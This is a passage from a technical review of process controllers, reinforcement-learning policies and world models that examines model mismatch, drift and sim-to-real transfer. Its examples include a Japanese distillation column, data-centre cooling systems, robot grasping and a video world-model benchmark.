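If the model assumes 2°C per tonne and the true value is 2.3°C, each move leaves an error 15% as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the temperature soon settles. If the true value is 4°C, each error is as large as the one before, and the temperature swings back and forth indefinitely. At 5°C, each swing is 50% larger than the last. If the true value is lower than the model's, the controller corrects too slowly. At 0.5°C, for example, each move removes only a quarter of the error. A larger λ damps the swings but slows the response when the model is right.

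MPC is commercially attractive mainly because it makes a plant steadier, so the plant can run closer to its limits. Yokogawa (2022) makes this point about advanced process control, the industry's broader term for such methods, and adds that they work poorly when there is rapid vaporisation, a major change in raw material or a change in machinery. The company was promoting a rival method at the time, but its list is plausible because engineers usually fit an MPC controller's model to tests around one operating point, and each of these can move the plant away from that point.

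### Looking for a mismatch while the plant runs

Engineers have three main ways to check whether the model inside a controller still fits the plant, and they usually combine them.

*Residual analysis* checks the model against ordinary operating records. If the model is right, its one-step prediction errors, called residuals, should look like noise, with an average of zero and no relation to earlier valve moves. If the model underestimates the effect of steam, the temperature will tend to rise more than predicted after the controller adds steam and fall more than predicted after it cuts back. A correlation between residuals and recent steam moves points to the part of the model that is wrong. Detectors such as CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold, can monitor the residuals continuously.

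Feedback makes the correlation harder to interpret, for the same reason that past records can link open steam valves with cold towers. If the controller adds steam during an hour of cold rain, extra steam and negative residuals appear together, so the model seems to overestimate the effect of steam even when its estimate is correct.

A *test signal* removes most of this ambiguity. Engineers add small, planned changes to the valve position, timed independently of the weather and the feed, and measure the response. It can be difficult to make the changes large enough for their effect to be distinguished from noise. Suppose the effect of steam has grown from 2°C to 2.3°C per tonne, and random noise in the temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5°C. If the test switches the steam between 1 tonne per hour above normal and 1 tonne below, the temperatures at the two settings should differ by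 4.6°C instead of 4.0°C. With 25 independent readings at each setting, the extra 0.6°C is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

With changes of only 0.1 tonne, the discrepancy shrinks to 0.06°C, and the same certainty takes 2,500 readings at each setting, or about three and a half days at one reading a minute. The larger test takes only 50 minutes, but it pushes the temperature 2.3°C above and below its target. If the column were running 2°C below a safety limit, the plant would first have to lower the temperature, and it would lose money while running further from the limit.

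Engineers can calculate a *performance index* without disturbing the plant. One common form of the Harris index is the smallest variance any controller could achieve divided by the measured variance. The minimum is above zero because the process takes time to respond. If steam takes five minutes to affect the temperature, no controller can remove a new, unforeseen disturbance during those five minutes. Engineers can estimate the minimum from routine data if they know this delay. A column with a minimum variance of 1 and a measured variance of 4 has an index of 0.25. If its index was 0.7 a year earlier, something has probably got worse, but the cause could just as easily be a sticking valve or poor tuning as a bad model. MPC also allows some extra variance to keep valve movements gentler, so an index below 1 is normal.

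These methods are much better at detecting a change in the plant than at detecting a constant error in a thermometer. If a thermometer always reads 6°C low, its reading still changes by the right amount when the steam changes, so a test signal doesn't reveal the error and the performance index stays the same. The residual would show a steady offset, but MPC normally corrects for it, as the controller of the overheated reactor did. An independent measurement, or a material or heat balance, is a better check.

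### Controllers trained in a simulator

MPC searches for a new plan at every step, whereas reinforcement learning does most of that search beforehand, in a simulator. Once installed, the resulting policy may run without making any predictions, so engineers have no residual to examine unless they also keep the simulator running alongside the plant.

Early work by Japanese researchers focused on *non-steady* operation, when conditions are changing, as during a startup or an upset. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes a system meant to assist human operators. Engineers give it knowledge about the plant, an objective and a scenario that leads to an undesirable state, and it uses simulation and reinforcement learning to work out a procedure. *Sim-to-real transfer in reinforcement learning-based, non-steady-state control* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) then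 presented a control framework designed to address the difference between the simulator and the real plant. Simulations of non-steady operation are harder to check because plants run steadily most of the time, which leaves fewer records of events such as startups.

Liang, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *A novel sim2real reinforcement learning algorithm for process control* that industrial processes mostly run under basic controllers that hold them near fixed settings. Operating records therefore contain little about how a process would behave away from those settings, which limits how well they can make up for a poor simulator. Their method trains a policy in a simulator with a "state adaptor" that adjusts simulated states to resemble real ones before the policy learns from them.

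The method also changes how the learning program evaluates its actions. Reinforcement learning commonly trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the total future reward with no fixed end point, so the critic's training target depends partly on its own estimates. Liang and colleagues instead use the return over a fixed number of steps, which gives the critic an actual value to learn from.

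The method was tested on a simulated industrial roasting process, where on average it improved the mean squared error by 1.96% and another measure, R, by 21.64%. The first gain is small. The test shows that the adaptor can help when engineers build both sides of the gap themselves, but a real furnace may differ from its simulator in ways they did not anticipate.

A 2026 experiment in colour mixing did use physical hardware. Mixing colours is a convenient test because a plausible model can be badly wrong. The average of blue and yellow on a computer screen is grey, but blue and yellow paint make green, because pigments absorb light. Adding too much pigment is also hard to undo, as is adding too much of an ingredient in many chemical processes. The researchers varied the design of the learning problem, including the information available to the policy, the reward, the rule for ending an attempt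 and the model of how colours mix. They then compared results in simulation with those on the real equipment.

When the task demanded a very precise match, policies trained with physics-based mixing models succeeded in up to 50% of real attempts, while policies trained with simplified models failed every time. This is good evidence that whether a policy transfers at all can depend on the simulator's physics. But even the best design missed the target at least half the time, in a process far simpler than distillation.

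### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The reinforcement-learning controller that has run a butadiene column at ENEOS Materials in Japan since 2022 looks unusually successful. Nearly all the public evidence about it comes from ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, so the figures below are company statements.

The project began in August 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. The column separates substances with similar boiling points, and sudden rain or snow can upset it by changing the air temperature. PID and advanced process control had both failed to automate its two valves. Before the project, Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had tried their learning algorithm on a training rig with three water tanks and on a simulated chemical plant. Yokogawa's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026) reports that training for the column took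 only 30 to 40 learning cycles.

The 2022 announcement says the simulator was generated from the plant's design information, but Control Global later reported that engineers built it from actual plant data. They may have used both. The difference matters for the sim-to-real gap because design information describes the column as it was meant to be, without the fouling and repairs reflected in operating data.

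Engineers checked the trained policy against past records, looking at its stability and at what it would have done when problems occurred. They then checked its recommendations on live data to see whether the column stayed stable, the product met its specification and veteran operators were satisfied. The 35-day trial under direct control followed in January and February 2022. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators telephoned several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator watching the valves cannot easily tell whether a strange action is a clever one or a sign that the policy is exploiting an error in its simulator. The staff say these operators came to trust the AI.

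The policy keeps the column's level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reduce that to 2%. It reportedly uses 40% less steam to maintain the level than earlier manual operation did, but that figure does not cover the rest of the plant's steam use. Differences in feed or weather between the manual and AI periods could explain part of the saving, though probably not most of it.

The evidence on drift is less clear. The column went through a scheduled maintenance shutdown soon after the 35-day trial. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says "the same AI control model could remain in use" even after engineers had modified the plant, which would be direct evidence that the policy tolerated an abrupt change. But the company's later account says that a new version of the model, "with even higher stability", started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Perhaps the old version still worked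 and the engineers chose to improve it anyway. If so, most of the following year's results belong to the new version. The staff were also working on another version at the time of that account. The four years of service that ENEOS Materials now reports are therefore good evidence that the policy works when people maintain it, but much weaker evidence that it would work if left alone while the plant changes.

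The policy holds the liquid level in a distillation column steady. Operators at Texas City misread this same quantity. If the level transmitter is faulty, the true level may be far from its target even while the reading stays within 5% of it. Product quality is a partly independent check, since large changes in level can spoil the separation, but it may reveal the error only after the column has run badly for some time.

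Yokogawa's other large deployment, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, is newer. The engineers introduced its agents in three phases and extended their control to the core of the process only in the last phase. In October 2025 Yokogawa reported that the plant was using 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity. It called these initial results and said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

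If a new version of the policy at Yokkaichi performs badly, operators can return to the earlier version or switch the program off. If they switch it off, people must go back to adjusting this column's two valves by hand. That fallback depends on the plant still having operators who have practised this, and they have fewer chances to practise with each year of successful automatic control.

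## Cooling plants: controllers that learn from operating records

The controller at Yokkaichi learned in a simulator. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind instead trained cooling controllers on the buildings' operating records. This removes the need for accurate equations, but most of the records show only how the previous controller ran the plant.

In a large data centre, air handlers on the server floor blow hot air from the servers across coils filled with cold water. A *chiller plant*, made up of chillers, pumps and outdoor cooling towers, then cools the water again. A controller can save energy by adjusting fan speeds, water temperatures and the number of machines running. If it cools too little, the servers may slow down or be damaged.

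### From recommendations to direct control

In 2016 Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40% with a machine-learning system that recommended settings to operators. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says this is still the industry's best-known benchmark. Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) announced a later version that controlled the cooling directly at several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperatures. The system picked the combination that met its safety constraints with the lowest predicted energy use. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings.

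*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it could be ordinary predictive control. Whether it is called reinforcement learning matters less for drift than the data the model learned from.

A Google team also tried model predictive control on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) used a simple linear model to set the fans and water valves of several dozen air handlers, replanning every 30 seconds. They had plenty of operating records but chose not to rely on them.

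### Why operating records are a narrow guide

Suppose a chiller plant has three pumps that draw 40 kW each, and everything else draws 0.5 kW per ton of cooling. (A ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed.) The old control rule runs one pump at 400 tons, two at 800 and three at 1,200, so the records show the plant drawing 240, 480 and 720 kW. All of these models fit the records perfectly:

power = 0.5 × load + 40 × pumps

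power = 0.6 × load

power = 0.7 × load − 40 × pumps

Only the top model is correct. In the bottom one, each extra pump saves 40 kW, so an optimiser using it would run all three pumps at 400 tons. That model would predict 160 kW, but the plant would draw 320 kW, a third more than under the old rule. Ten more years of the same records would not expose the error, because the old rule never runs the pumps any other way.

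Lazic and colleagues had a similar problem because their existing controllers held the air leaving each air handler a fixed amount warmer than the water entering it. A model could fit the records by learning that offset, without learning what the fans and valves do.

They therefore trained the same model on three different sets of data and let each version control the server floor's cooling for about a day. One version learned from a week of operating records. Another learned from three hours in which the program changed fans and valves at random, within a safe range taken from past operation. The last learned from three hours in which a controller always chose the action its current model rated best. At similar loads and water temperatures, cooling cost 3 to 12% more with the version trained on records than with the one trained on random changes, even though the records contained 56 times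 as much data. With the last version, cooling cost 18 to 31% more than with the one trained on random changes. Each test was short, but the order was the same in all four combinations of load and water temperature compared. New data therefore helps little unless the actions in it vary enough.

Random changes within a safe range don't show what happens outside it, and the effects of those changes may be different later. Lazic and colleagues note that a long-running system might need to explore again because of drift, but they don't discuss it further. While in control, their program updated its model only with readings that it had mispredicted by more than two standard deviations. This kept data from long periods of steady running from outweighing the more informative data, but a slow drift could go uncorrected until it caused errors that large.

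### The control loop at two commercial sites

Google and DeepMind later worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, to control chiller plants at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give an unusually full account of what went wrong along the way. Every five minutes, the controller followed these steps:

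1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flows and which machines were on.
2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which obeyed the facility's 59 rules about permitted settings.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest values of 24 readings that had limits.
4. It discarded any combination likely to break a limit.
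5. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy score. On 5% of occasions it instead tried one that looked promising but uncertain.
6. The building-management system checked the choice and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

In step 4, a combination survives only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the spread of their predictions, u is the limit and α was set to 1. If the water must stay at or below 45°F, a prediction of 44.2°F with a spread of 0.5°F passes, but the same prediction with a spread of 1°F fails. The energy score in step 5 carries a similar penalty for uncertainty, except when the controller is exploring, when uncertainty counts in an action's favour.

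Trane's existing rule-based controller had produced less than a year of records, in which many settings never changed. The first models predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, but their predictions hardly changed when the settings changed. Ordinary error scores did not reveal this. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a related weakness across the field, where researchers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy it saves.

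Luo and colleagues responded by writing "unit tests" for the model. In each test, they took a real situation, changed one setting, such as the chiller temperature by 0.5°F, and compared the change in the prediction with what cooling engineers and careful analysis of past data led them to expect. The average score over a few dozen such relationships became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To raise that score, they cut the available measurements from 176 to 50 and sometimes accepted a larger prediction error. The model still could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. The team then dropped the rule-based controller's records and trained only on data from the AI's own operation, which was about a tenth as much.

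The limits were also hard to specify. A facility manager can usually tell whether a particular situation is acceptable, but nobody had ever had to write down every limit in advance. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller also broke them. The engineers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane to relax the limits. They also used a hand-written rule instead of the learned model to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours and the model's horizon was only 15 minutes.

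The plants also changed over time as scale and dirt built up in the chillers. Temperature readings drifted as sensors lost calibration, then jumped when technicians recalibrated them. The team retrained the model every day on all the data collected so far, so it might adapt slowly to an abrupt change. After 60 days of AI control, one day of readings from a recalibrated sensor would make up less than 2% of the training data.

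A learned correction can help or do harm, depending on which sensor is wrong. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F on the main thermometer. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main thermometer is right. If that thermometer reads 2°F low, the water is at 47°F and the controller has removed a safety margin that the old rule kept by accident. If technicians later correct the chiller's thermometer, the same setting will make the main thermometer read 47°F, which is above the limit.

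Compared with Trane's rules, the controller cut energy use by about 9% at the university and 13% at the commercial complex. The researchers could not tell how much each of their fixes contributed because they had too little time to test versions side by side.

### Newer controllers trained on records

The most thoroughly documented recent deployment was at a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms. During 2024 it controlled the rooms' air-cooling units for more than 2,000 hours. The operator first let it run 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. The cold air supplied to the servers stayed below its 25°C limit throughout.

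The method learns from the records without trying new actions on the plant. Training favours actions with high predicted value but penalises those far from the recorded ones. It also penalises actions for which the model's predictions forwards and backwards in time disagree, on the principle that the underlying physics should work in both directions. This second penalty gives the policy some basis for choosing settings the old controller did not use.

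Some protection of this kind is necessary. On a test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22°C, two rival learning methods used less energy but let the air get too warm. One of them, conservative Q-learning, is a well-known pessimistic method, so pessimism in training was not enough to keep the air cool on that rig. Zhan and colleagues suggest collecting new data and retraining every few months. This should work better for slow fouling than for a sensor that changes overnight.

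*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that a policy learned from past data, without a simulator, reduced energy use by 20.9% in an occupied house in Indiana. The policy took a third less effort to deploy than model predictive control. According to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*, the two companies planned a trial, starting in July 2026, of a system that predicts the thermal state of servers and adjusts the cooling to match.

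### Measuring savings when the weather changes

A cooling plant uses less energy on a cool day, whichever controller runs it. Suppose it draws 100 kW in cool hours and 200 kW in warm hours under both an AI controller and the old one. If 60% of the AI's hours are cool and 40% of the old controller's are, the plant averages 140 kW under the AI and 160 kW under the old controller. The AI appears to save 12.5%, but the difference comes entirely from the weather.

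Luo and colleagues alternated the AI and Trane's rules daily for three months, so both ran in similar weather and on similar days of the week. They excluded the two hours after each handover, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's decisions. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers only within matching groups, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. In the example above, this method would correctly give zero.

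This is the strongest comparison here, though it covers only part of a year. The tests ran between seasons, and the AI saved more when the weather was cool and the load low, so a full year in a hot climate might show smaller savings. But the engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test, so the savings over a typical plant could be larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reasonably classifies the work as two live experiments, not a lasting deployment.

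Google's 2018 figures are harder to interpret. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over past performance grew from 12% to around 30% in nine months, and they attribute the growth to additional data. Their measure, electrical power per ton of cooling, adjusts for changes in load but not in weather, and each ton takes less power in colder weather. They plot an average over the previous twelve months, which partly evens out the seasons but cannot separate the AI's effect from that of new equipment or an unusually mild year.

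Even a fair comparison can miss energy used elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% in the energy used by the air-cooling units relative to the servers. This ratio excludes the chillers, which may have had to do more work because the policy tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves further. The highest figures, 20 and 21%, also compare runs of one to two days in autumn with ordinary control in May. Comparisons within the same week in May gave 14 to 18%. In the room with the 21% figure, the units' consumption fell from about 4.3% of the servers' energy to 3.4%, a saving of less than 1% of the servers' energy.

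Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, examine this boundary problem in buildings where an advanced controller runs only some of the rooms. If it lets one room get colder in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heaters work harder. When energy prices change slowly, the overstatement divided by the true saving is

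α₁₂ / α₁₀,

where α₁₂ measures how easily heat passes between the controlled room and its neighbour, and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled room to the outdoors. For a room with no outside surface, the ratio is infinite and the whole apparent saving is false. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, only 34 controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 explicitly allowed for this heat flow.

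Their later paper, *Adjacent Heat Transfer Effects Can Bias Savings Estimates* (2026), quantifies the problem in a simulated two-storey house. Over one winter, with electricity prices that varied by time of day, the controlled ground floor saved $103, but the floor above cost $41 more. The true saving was $62, so counting only the ground floor overstated it by 65%. With a flat price, the overstatement was 185%, close to the 190% that the formula gives for this house.

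### What the 2018 safeguards would catch

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. They do not discuss drift, so the assessments below are inferences from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Drift it should catch | Drift it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding actions with uncertain predictions | Input drift, such as record heat or an unfamiliar load | Fouling or wear at familiar settings |
| Checking actions in the cloud and again on site | Any drift that leads the model to choose a forbidden setting | A permitted setting that has become harmful |
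| Continuous monitoring of safety limits | Any drift that pushes a reading past its limit | Drift in the sensor that supplies the reading |
| Automatic switch to a neutral state | Whatever the monitoring detects | Whatever the monitoring misses |
| Smooth transfer between controllers | None, but it prevents a jolt during the switch | All |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | None, but it should reveal a lost connection | Wrong readings sent over a working connection |
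| Ordinary control rules as a backup | None, but the rules do not depend on the learned model | Sensor drift that also affects the rules |
| Operator override | Changes that people notice | Slow changes and plausible false readings |

The uncertainty filter may not react when the equipment changes but its inputs look normal, as happened with the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's tests. The two-layer check works even when the model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, because it compares the proposed setting with fixed limits and does not use the prediction. But those limits do not change as equipment fouls, so a water temperature that was safe with a clean heat exchanger may be too warm with a fouled one.

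In the later Trane system, control returned to the ordinary rules if the AI broke a limit by more than the permitted amount or found no acceptable action. Either company could also switch the AI off. A person at the building then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume, which prevented it from repeatedly regaining control while the problem remained.

None of the eight safeguards is designed to detect wasted energy. If scale builds up in a chiller and the controller keeps choosing settings that suited a clean one, every temperature may stay within its limits while the electricity bill rises. The alternate-day trial could have revealed this, because the plant ran on its ordinary rules every other day, which gave a regular comparison. Once the AI runs all the time, the operator loses that comparison unless some days are still run on the ordinary rules.

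### Meta's simulator

Meta also chose not to let a controller experiment on a live data centre. Meta (2022) explains that models fitted to sensor data are highly accurate in normal conditions but may not generalise beyond them, so its engineers built a simulator from heat-balance equations and details of the building, including its shape, materials, equipment efficiencies and control rules.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training a policy to set the airflow. Training starts from real past conditions, tests different airflows in a simulator and keeps those with the best results as examples for the policy to learn from. The simulator can supply conditions that never appeared in the records, which avoids the problem with the three pumps. However, the accuracy of the simulator's equations limits the policy, and choosing the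 best simulated results favours any airflow whose cooling the simulator overestimates.

The policy has set the airflow directly in the pilot region since 2021. Meta reports average cuts there of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water use, with temperatures always within specification. In 2024 the company was extending the system to its other existing data centres.

Meta tested its simulator on a severe Texas storm in February 2021, when the outdoor temperature fell to −2°F (−19°C). Engineers gave it only the starting conditions and 15 days of outdoor conditions, server load, and set points for temperature and airflow. Its predictions of the temperature of the air entering the server hall were off by 0.5°F on average and were not consistently too high or too low. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3°F.

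The storm is a demanding test of whether the model holds up outside normal conditions, and a model trained on ordinary records could easily fail it. The temperature is easier to predict, however, because the building's controls hold the incoming air close to a set point that the engineers had given the simulator. The policy saves energy by reducing airflow, and the main danger is that the air then warms too much before it reaches the servers. Neither published check measures how much the air warms when airflow is reduced. Luo and colleagues' unit tests addressed this kind of question by changing one setting and examining the predicted effect, although their expected answers came partly from past data and could go out of date.

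The two approaches also respond differently as equipment and sensors degrade. A model retrained every day will eventually reflect a clogged filter or a worn fan, along with any error in the sensors. Meta's simulator takes equipment efficiencies as inputs, so a drifting sensor does not automatically corrupt its equations, but it treats a worn fan as new until someone updates the fan's efficiency value.

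## Robots: success in simulation compared with success on hardware

A small airflow error in Meta's simulator produces a small temperature error. Robots that handle objects have less margin for error, because a grip that is slightly too weak drops the object. Many robot policies still learn in physics simulators, where dropping an object does no damage. Developers also test policies in learned world models, which generate video of what the robot's cameras would see.

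### Training in a physics simulator

A physics simulator contains a description of the robot and its surroundings, including the shape and mass of each part, the strength of the motors and the friction between surfaces. Reinforcement learning then repeats a loop:

1. The policy receives simulated readings, such as joint angles and a camera image, and chooses an action.
2. The simulator calculates the forces on every object and moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second.
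3. When the attempt ends, the program scores it, for example with 1 for a lifted object and 0 for a dropped one.
4. After many attempts, training adjusts the policy so that actions with high scores become more likely.

A policy can also learn by imitation, as in *TDC* (2026), which describes a method for tasks that involve a lot of contact. The researchers scan real objects into simulated scenes, where a program with privileged access to the simulator's data performs the task. A policy that works from camera images then learns to copy only the successful runs. With either method, the policy learns what succeeds under the simulator's physics, including any errors in that physics.

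### Why contact and friction are hard to simulate

A robot arm moving through air is fairly easy to simulate because its path depends mainly on masses and motor forces that engineers can measure. Contact is harder to simulate because forces change abruptly. The force between a finger and a table is zero until they touch, then climbs steeply within a fraction of a millimetre. Friction also varies with dust, moisture and wear, but simulators often reduce it to one number for each pair of surfaces, the *coefficient of friction* μ. This is the largest sideways force the contact can carry, divided by the force pressing the surfaces together.

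Suppose two fingers each press on an object of mass m with a force N. They can lift it if

2μN ≥ mg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.5 kg object weighs 4.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons, and a policy that presses with 5.5 succeeds every time. If the real μ is 0.4, each finger needs 6.1 newtons, so the policy drops the object every time. An error of 0.1 in one parameter cuts the success rate from 100% to zero.

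### System identification and domain randomisation

*System identification* adjusts the simulator to match measurements from the real equipment. Engineers make the robot perform some movements, repeat them in the simulator, and choose the physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, that minimise

Σ ‖y_k − ŷ_k(ξ)‖²,

where y_k is a real measurement and ŷ_k(ξ) is the simulated value.

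A simulator can fit the measurements with the wrong parameters. Pushing an object slowly across a table takes a force of μmg, so a 0.5 kg object with a μ of 0.4 and a 0.4 kg object with a μ of 0.5 are indistinguishable by pushing alone. If the fingers have the same friction as the table, however, lifting the heavier object takes a grip force of 6.1 newtons per finger, and lifting the lighter one takes 3.9. The fit also goes out of date as the gripper pads wear.

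*Domain randomisation* allows for uncertain parameters by varying them during training. Before each simulated attempt, the program draws new values of ξ from a chosen range. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result:

max_π E_{ξ∼p}[J_ξ(π)],

where J_ξ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π under physics ξ, and p is the distribution of the draws. Developers often vary colours, lighting and camera positions as well.

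In the gripping example, suppose μ is drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7 during training. A force of 8.2 newtons per finger works throughout that range, including at the real value of 0.4. A force of 7 newtons fails only when μ is below 0.35, which is an eighth of the draws, so training may produce a policy that uses 7 newtons if a harder grip damages some objects. A wider range makes the policy more tolerant of differences in friction but can make it squeeze harder than necessary, much as robust planning reduced the reactor's throughput.

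The range also has to include the real value. If the pads wear until μ is 0.25, each finger must apply 9.8 newtons, and even the 8.2-newton grip fails. Engineers can combine the two methods by measuring what they can and randomising around the result. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, a 2018 paper that *TRANSIC* (2024) cites, adapts the randomisation using real-world experience. Randomisation can also train a policy with memory to estimate friction from recent slips, which Khan and Šiljak's world models could not do.

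Some methods keep the least certain values out of the learned policy. In *TDC*, the policy predicts the direction in which the arm should give way, while an operator sets the stiffness and force on the real robot. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026), a policy trained in simulation makes the high-level decisions and a model predictive controller carries them out. The researchers tuned a few values, such as mass and stiffness, for the hardware but did not retrain the policy. Pushing succeeded in all 10 trials for most objects, including some not used in training. Repositioning an object with help from its surroundings succeeded in 88% of 25 trials, and the researchers suspect that the failures came from the camera tracking rather than the physics. The trials are few, but they show that a policy can transfer well when a feedback controller handles the contact.

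A policy that succeeds with one object on one surface may still depend on the friction between them. *From Prediction to Action* (2026) describes a broader test, in which cable-shaping policies trained entirely in simulation work on soft, medium and stiff cables and on both smooth cloth and bare cork.

### A table 6 mm too high

Even after domain randomisation, a gripper may end up a few millimetres off target. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, calls this the "last centimeter gap". The EPFL study used domain randomisation to train a policy in a simulator that treats objects as perfectly rigid. The real robot was then fitted with a *compliant* gripper, which yields when it meets resistance, with no change to the training.

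When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, a rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. A compliant gripper lifted it in 63.3% and triggered a stop in 16.7%.

Compliance probably helps by limiting the force that a positioning error produces. Suppose a rigid gripper pressing on a table builds up 50 newtons of force per millimetre. If it is commanded to go 6 mm below the surface, the force rises towards 300 newtons, and a safety stop is likely. If the fingers contain a spring that compresses by 1 mm for every 2 newtons, the same error produces only about 12 newtons.

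The percentages are consistent with 30 attempts per gripper, in which lifts rose from 11 to 19 and stops fell from 16 to 5. If those were the counts, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall in stops, but it could more plausibly explain part of the rise in lifts. Hughes reports that compliance "generally" improved results across other changes, so there may have been exceptions.

A compliant gripper reduces the force that the simulator's error produces, without correcting the error itself. It should therefore also help with some kinds of drift, such as a camera mount slipping by a few millimetres. It would not help a robot that reaches for the wrong object. More than a third of the attempts with the compliant gripper still failed to lift anything.

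### Testing policies in generated video

Developers also use simulators to decide whether a policy is ready for hardware, because testing on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human work. But according to *PolaRiS* (2025), existing simulated benchmarks have been unreliable guides for improving policies, because their images and physics differ too much from reality. *PolaRiS* turns short video scans of real places into simulated scenes, and results in these scenes correlate much more strongly with real performance than results on those benchmarks.

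A video world model replaces a simulator's hand-written physics with predictions learned from recordings. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The robot's control policy then chooses its next movements from those images, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a vision-language model judges from the generated video whether the robot completed the task. Nobody has to build the scene or specify the friction. But the policy sees only generated images, so an error in them can change what it does next.

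### Replaying recorded movements: WorldOracle

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this feedback to test the world model alone. They recorded real attempts at a task, then gave each model the opening image and all the recorded movements. An accurate model should generate a video that matches the recording, including any failures.

The benchmark, from October 2026, has 335 recorded evaluation episodes. People controlled the AgiBot G2 robot in 100 of them and the YAM robot in 75, and used their own hands in another 100. In the remaining 60, a learned policy controlled the G2. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each episode directed by a person lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, about 40% of which fail.

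The failures matter because a model trained mostly on successes may show success whatever the robot does. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows it holding the fruit. A developer who relied on the video would count this failure as a success.

Duan and colleagues score each video from 0 to 100 on four measures:

- *Physical state correctness* is whether each attempt ends as it really did, for example with the drawer closed.
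- *Interaction spatial alignment* is whether the arm or hand and the object stay in the right places throughout.
- *Key interaction area fidelity* is whether the arm or hand and the object look right in close-up.
- *Multi-view action coherence* is whether the arm is in the right place in every camera view, for models that generate several views.

The table gives the scores for the G2 under human control and for human hands. The average leaves out the multi-view score, which most of the models do not have.

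| Model | Outcome | Position | Close-up | Multi-view | Average, full episode | Average, first 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgiBot G2** | | | | | | |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 60 | 73 | 56 | 97 | 63 | 74 |
| IRASim | 42 | 38 | 25 | – | 35 | 49 |
| Ctrl-World | 38 | 29 | 23 | 39 | 30 | 50 |
| DreamDojo | 38 | 18 | 25 | – | 27 | 51 |
| Cosmos 3 | 33 | 25 | 21 | – | 27 | 54 |
| **Human hands** | | | | | | |
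| JointControlVideo | 56 | 24 | 8 | – | 29 | 44 |
| OSCAR | 49 | 16 | 18 | – | 28 | 43 |
| Cosmos 3 | 30 | 9 | 11 | – | 17 | 34 |

The two groups are not directly comparable because the G2 models were trained on 1,779 extra episodes from that robot, while the human-hand models had no such training. About a fifth of the attempts in those episodes were failures or poor executions. People's preferences between pairs of videos matched the scores in 88 to 93% of cases, so the scores are a reasonable guide to which video is closer to reality.

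GE-Sim 2.0 is clearly the best model on the G2, but its outcome score is modest. About 60% of the real attempts succeeded, so a model that always showed a success would get roughly 60% of the outcomes right. That figure is only roughly comparable with the outcome score, which can average several criteria for each attempt. GE-Sim 2.0's original training also included a robot similar to the G2, which gave it an advantage. Its lead over the next-best model in the first 30 seconds was 20 points on the G2 but only 7 on the YAM robot.

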